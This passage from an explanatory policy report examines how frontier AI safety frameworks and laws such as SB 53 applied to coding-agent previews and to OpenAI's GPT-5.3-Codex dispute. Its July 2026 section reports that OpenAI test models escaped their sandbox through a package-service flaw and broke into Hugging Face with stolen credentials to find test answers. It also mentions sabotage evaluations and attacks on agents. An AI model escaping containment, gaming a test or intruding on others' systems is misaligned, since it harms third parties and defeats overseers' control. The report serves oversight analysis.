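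- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated.

A footnote includes "agent scaffolding" among those techniques, and Claude Code is scaffolding of this kind. Work on the agent therefore counted towards a new assessment, but it was measured only in calendar time because Anthropic said it had no way yet to measure how much such techniques added. The six-month rule would not have caught a new tool that made the model far more capable within a week, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment at any time.

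Anthropic did not define deployment in the policy or mention previews or betas. The closest it came was a footnote on "limited deployments", for which it expected to share evaluation details with the US government instead of the public.

OpenAI's framework, revised a month before Codex launched, comes closest to covering an agent itself. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. Its examples include agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features". The framework doesn't define deployment or include a rule for previews.

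Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, tied its safety checks to the model. The company planned to test its "most powerful frontier models" regularly. If a model reached a critical capability level, a governance body had to approve a safety case, a written argument that the risks were acceptably low, before "general availability deployment". Google defined that as public deployment "intended for production use" without significant restrictions on who could use the model or how. Of the three companies, only Google used wording that might have treated a preview differently from a finished product.

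### How the texts applied to the launches

Claude Code was a preview of an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fully released model with its own assessment. Anthropic's policy required no further assessment of the agent. Anthropic could add tools to Claude Code throughout the spring without reaching the six-month mark for a new assessment, and by the end of the preview the company had released and assessed new models.

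Codex was less straightforward because codex-1 was a new variant of o3. Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. The addendum's half-page argument that o3's results still applied was therefore what the framework required, though OpenAI published little evidence for it.

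The decision to let Codex use the internet from 3 June 2025 is a harder case. Internet access was arguably a significant new feature, and it changed what a hijacked agent could do. But the framework requires a new assessment only if a change makes the old report on the model's capabilities "no longer reasonably applicable". Internet access doesn't make a model much better at designing a weapon, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the report still applied, and the framework gave it no reason to check whether customers' code was still safe.

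Jules ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had assessed. Google's clause on general availability didn't apply, because the model hadn't reached a critical level. Anyone in a supported country could use Jules, and Google advertised it for work on real codebases, which sounds like production use. But if the model had reached a critical level, Google could have argued that a "beta" agent wasn't yet meant for production, and the framework could have allowed it to open the product to the public before the review.

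### Did the preview label lower the standard?

There is no public evidence that a company ran fewer or easier tests because it had labelled its agent a preview. Anthropic applied the same safety level to Claude 3.7 Sonnet everywhere, published the model's system card, and did not use the footnote on limited deployments. OpenAI published a safety document for Codex on launch day, although it had released GPT-4.1, which was not a preview, without a safety report.

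OpenAI's preview of Codex blocked network access, a stricter rule than the later product had. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI described the block as a "cautious approach" while it gathered early feedback. It loosened the block because users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. OpenAI also lists gradual release to wider groups of users among the safeguards that could support a High model, so a preview can count as a safeguard under its framework. Codex was a weak example because OpenAI opened it to several classes of subscriber worldwide on the first day.

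The evidence against Google concerns when it published results. The "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro delayed its model card, but that label applied to the model, not to Jules, and Google had published the missing results before the Jules beta opened. The frameworks also set no standard for agents, so a preview label could do little to lower one. None of them treated the removal of an agent's preview label as a reason for a new assessment.

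### Is testing the model enough?

There is a good argument that assessing the model is enough to cover the agent. All three companies tested their models as agents, with tools such as command lines and code editors, as their frameworks called for. Google aimed to cover "systems that will likely be produced with the model". OpenAI called for testing with the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refused. If a model can't carry out a major attack under those conditions, it probably can't do so inside a more restricted product.

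Later tests used setups closer to the released products. In early 2026, the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal tool, with its approval prompts and sandbox switched off. Switching off these protections is a sensible way to find out how dangerous the model could be, but it meant the test couldn't show whether they work.

Capability tests would also have missed several of the flaws researchers found in the agents. Jules leaked files through its open network connection, and the attacks through Claude Code's settings file didn't depend on the model. In each case, the danger came from what the company had connected to the model and when the agent asked for permission.

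Testing the model is a reasonable way to assess the risk of the catastrophes the frameworks describe, but it covers very little of what went wrong for users of coding agents. Although the companies acknowledged that the frameworks were only part of their safety work, they didn't publish equally definite standards for the rest.

OpenAI's framework lists limits on internet access, credentials and files as possible safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Blocking network access was a product decision for codex-1, but it could become part of the required safety argument for a stronger model that crosses a threshold in the framework.

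A criminal hacking for profit used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations and did serious damage, but Anthropic's 2024 policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had promised only to keep assessing the danger, with tests before or after deployment. Google's framework came closer to covering this case, with a threshold for models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture". It is unclear whether Claude would have met that threshold, because Anthropic didn't measure how much work it saved the criminal.

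### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The wording of OpenAI's framework became a legal question in February 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability in cybersecurity, so it decided to treat the model as if it did. The model passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests, which no earlier model had done. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks. Sam Altman described the classification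 more simply, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

The rating brought extra safeguards against misuse by customers, including monitoring, restrictions on suspicious accounts and a programme that gives verified security professionals fuller access. The dispute, however, was about OpenAI's own use of the model.

#### The disputed clause

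The framework's main table requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could get around the company's own monitoring and sandboxes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the April 2025 revision, pointed out at the time that cybersecurity is the only category with this requirement at the High level.

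OpenAI said in a note on the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it had "recently realized" this clause was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a major cyberattack. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

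The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore violating SB 53, a California law that took effect in January. The law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. The penalties could run into millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

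Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets each company write its own plan and change it when necessary. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the text before the release. It said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

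OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the model had been through the company's full testing process, that proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

#### Which reading fits the text?

The table partly supports OpenAI's reading. The column describing the danger of a model bypassing OpenAI's safeguards includes the words "in conjunction with", and if the danger depends on autonomy, it makes sense that the required safeguards would too. But the column listing those safeguards contains no such condition.

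An appendix makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. It lists arguments a company could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which a company could support with a test showing that the model can't act on its own. This implies that a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, and that OpenAI would still have to show that its model lacks it. But OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

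The other evidence in the card is mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours. That shows persistence, but OpenAI's definition requires much more, including deceiving people when an attack depends on it. Apollo Research found that the model was better than any it had previously tested at sabotaging AI research when told to, though the model rarely acted deceptively.

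The interpretation mattered because OpenAI didn't have all the safeguards that the stricter reading would require. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment, but it took the results as a sign that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment.

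Nolan covered the dispute from February into July and reported no public decision on the question by California's attorney general. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### The July 2026 escape

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked its models to complete a hacking test and had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

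KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the sandbox had one link to the outside, an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and got in using stolen credentials and other means. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

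This undermined an assumption behind all the agents' sandboxes, although it was not a failure of the Codex cloud container. A link to package servers looks harmless and is hard to do without. In a letter to OpenAI from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had "failed to confirm" that its isolated environment was actually isolated.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's defence from February. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had operated independently for days. Johnston said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident shows how soon the missing safeguards could matter, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, since at least two of the models involved were newer.

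OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached "Critical", the level above High, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Calvin and Johnston thought the models appeared to have reached it, though Johnston noted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating and said it was conducting a review.

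By late August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had also slowed work on its Astra model because of critical cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed the new security measures for "great cost and delays to frontier research".

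### How the law treats previews and research

None of the three launches came under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025. Neither law, as passed, creates a separate category for previews.

SB 53 treats a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to an outside party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might argue that a research preview fits this exception, since Anthropic said it wanted to learn from Claude Code's users. The argument would be weak for a service that thousands of people pay for and use in their ordinary work.

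The law would still have applied unevenly to the three launches. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. OpenAI might have had to publish one for Codex, depending on whether codex-1 counted as a substantially modified version of o3. Jules used a model that Google had already released, so adding an agent with an open internet connection would not by itself have required a new report.

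Under the EU's AI Act, a company releases a model or system when it supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free, so a free public beta can count as a release. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for developers of the most capable models to produce a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's framework under the code.

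Both laws are more lenient before a model is released. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development on a model that hasn't reached the market. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to KQED, the requirement covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

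Such exemptions exist because developers need to test dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, and heavy rules could discourage this testing. But the July test harmed a company that had no part in it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, with monitoring for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data. Calvin welcomed the request and noted that the idea of a model being dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

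Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, criticized the proposal, telling Fortune that smaller competitors might struggle to afford the safeguards that OpenAI could. When OpenAI published the request, California's legislative session had days left, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

### What the frameworks cover now

| Company | Rule at launch | Wording in 2026 |
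|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full assessment of a "notably more capable" model | Risk Reports, with rules on their scope, timing and external review |
| OpenAI | Assessment of any deployment that might reach a new threshold | The April 2025 rule still applied in February, and a rewrite of its safety rules was under way in August |
| Google | Approval of a safety case before "general availability" if a model reached a critical level | Assessment before a new model's first "external deployment" |

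Google has made the clearest change affecting previews. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google. The company may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. A new model released as a public beta would now need an assessment first, but one released only to a small test group, as Jules was in December 2024, might not.

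The rule still covers models, so if Google built another agent like Jules on a model it had already assessed, the agent alone would not trigger a new assessment. Google does now consider a model's "affordances", roughly what it is able to do in a given setting, when it identifies risks. These could include tools and network access, but Google set no threshold for them. It also dropped the separate threshold for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, which was the closest match to the 2025 extortion campaign. The remaining cyber threshold covers "high impact" attacks that cause severe harm.

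Anthropic has reorganised its policy more thoroughly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports and a safety roadmap, and the AI Safety Levels that once organised the policy now appear in an appendix. Later that April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, to request external reviews of the Risk Reports.

These revisions have also softened some of the companies' promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development as their models approached certain limits. OpenAI has said that future versions of its framework will state explicitly that the disputed safeguards depend on long-range autonomy. A company in OpenAI's position with GPT-5.3-Codex would then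 have to show much less.
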